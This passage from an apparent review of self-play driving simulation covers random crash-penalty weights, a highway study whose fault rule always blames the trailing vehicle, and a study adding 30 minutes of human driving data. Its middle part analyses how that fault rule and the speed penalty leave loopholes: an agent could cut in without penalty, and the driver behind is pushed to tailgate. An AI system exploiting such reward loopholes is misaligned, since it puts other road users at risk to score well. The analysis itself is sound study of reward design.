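The random reward weights give a rare measurement of how one driver's priorities affect others. In this version, reaching a waypoint adds 0.25 to a driver's reward, and hitting a car at speed $v$ (in m/s) subtracts $C(1+0.1v)$, with $C$ drawn between 0 and 1 for each driver. A crash at 10 m/s cancels the reward from eight waypoints for a driver with $C$ = 1, but from less than one for a driver with $C$ = 0.1. Drivers with $C$ below 0.5 can also continue after a crash.

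Drivers whose weight on avoiding crashes, $C$, was below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions. If drivers met at random, only 19% of pairs would include such a driver, so those pairs collided about four times as often as the rest. Part of the excess may come from these drivers staying on the road after a crash and having another. The other driver's weight made little difference, even when it was high.

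### Blaming the car behind

On a highway, self-play has to cope with higher speeds and with trucks that can't brake or turn like cars. Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, trained one policy to drive both cars and tractor-trailers, with different target speeds and ranges of acceleration. They found it important for stable training to penalize only the driver at fault in a collision. For vehicles $i$ and $j$, driver $i$ is at fault if

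$$(p_j - p_i)\cdot f_j > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_j$$

where $p$ is a vehicle's position, $f_j$ is the direction in which $j$ is pointing and $\ell_j$ is its length. In plain terms, the vehicle behind is to blame. If neither is clearly behind, both are.

This makes sense when a driver runs into slower traffic, but it works badly for cut-ins. Suppose an agent in a 5 m car cuts in with its center 4.5 m ahead of the center of the next car, and they touch. Because 4.5 m is more than half the car's length (2.5 m), the driver behind gets the whole penalty and the agent gets none. CARLA's scoring, by contrast, penalizes an agent that another car hits from behind.

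The speed term also penalizes a driver who is cut off for a slowdown that the other driver caused. Each driver loses 0.07 per time step for every m/s of difference from its target speed. If a cut-in slows the driver behind by 5 m/s, that driver loses 0.35 per step until it can speed up again. After eight steps it has lost 2.8, slightly more than the penalty for one step of an at-fault collision at the end of training (2.69). Taken literally, the formula gives the driver behind a reason to follow dangerously closely instead of dropping back.

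Qiu and colleagues started the trained vehicles from 512 real highway scenes recorded in Germany and let them drive for 10 s. On average, 96.3% reached their goals without causing a collision, and the agent-collision rate was 0.7%. The corresponding figures were 26.6% and 19.5% for an earlier self-play method, from *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained on the same synthetic highways. The new policy's trajectories were also 13% closer to real highway recordings than IDM's were, on one distance measure.

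That resemblance is weak evidence of considerate driving, because the measure summarizes whole trajectories and a few unpleasant cut-ins would barely change it. The study doesn't report headways or how hard anyone braked, so it is unknown how often a trained agent uses the loophole in the fault rule.

### Adding half an hour of human driving

If self-play settles on conventions that people don't share, a designer can add some human driving to pull it back. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained agents with a very simple reward: 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and nothing else. They then trained a second group with the same reward and a penalty for choosing actions that differed from those of a network trained to imitate human drivers. That network had learned from only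 30 minutes of driving. (Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar penalty at the on-ramp, with IDM in place of people.)

In the main test, the agent drove among recorded human drivers, who couldn't react to it. The table compares the two groups. Impact speed is the change in velocity in collisions where the agent was at fault.

| | Self-play only | Self-play with human data |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
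| Average impact | 2.1 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| Worst impact | 14.8 m/s | 7.4 m/s |
| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Collisions of any kind among copies of itself | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Average time to finish | 3.8 s | 6.4 s |

The agents trained by self-play alone drove in a great hurry, although their reward had no term for speed. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute this to discounting, which makes a reward worth less the later the agent collects it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.68 after 3.8 s and 0.53 after 6.4 s.

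The human data also appears to have made the agents more considerate. In the researchers' videos, agents trained with it keep longer gaps, avoid cutting in and yield at intersections, while the self-play agents squeeze through narrow openings and swerve around other cars. This comparison comes closest to testing whether consideration emerges by itself, and here it mostly didn't. But the evidence is a qualitative reading of selected videos, and pure self-play may have looked worse with this very sparse reward than it would with a richer one like Gigaflow's.

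However, agents with the human data left the road more than twice as often among the recorded drivers. In 200 scenes chosen for their difficulty, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, though some recorded drivers cut in so abruptly that the agent could hardly have avoided them. Agents that imitate human drivers also pick up their habits, including any habit of making others brake.
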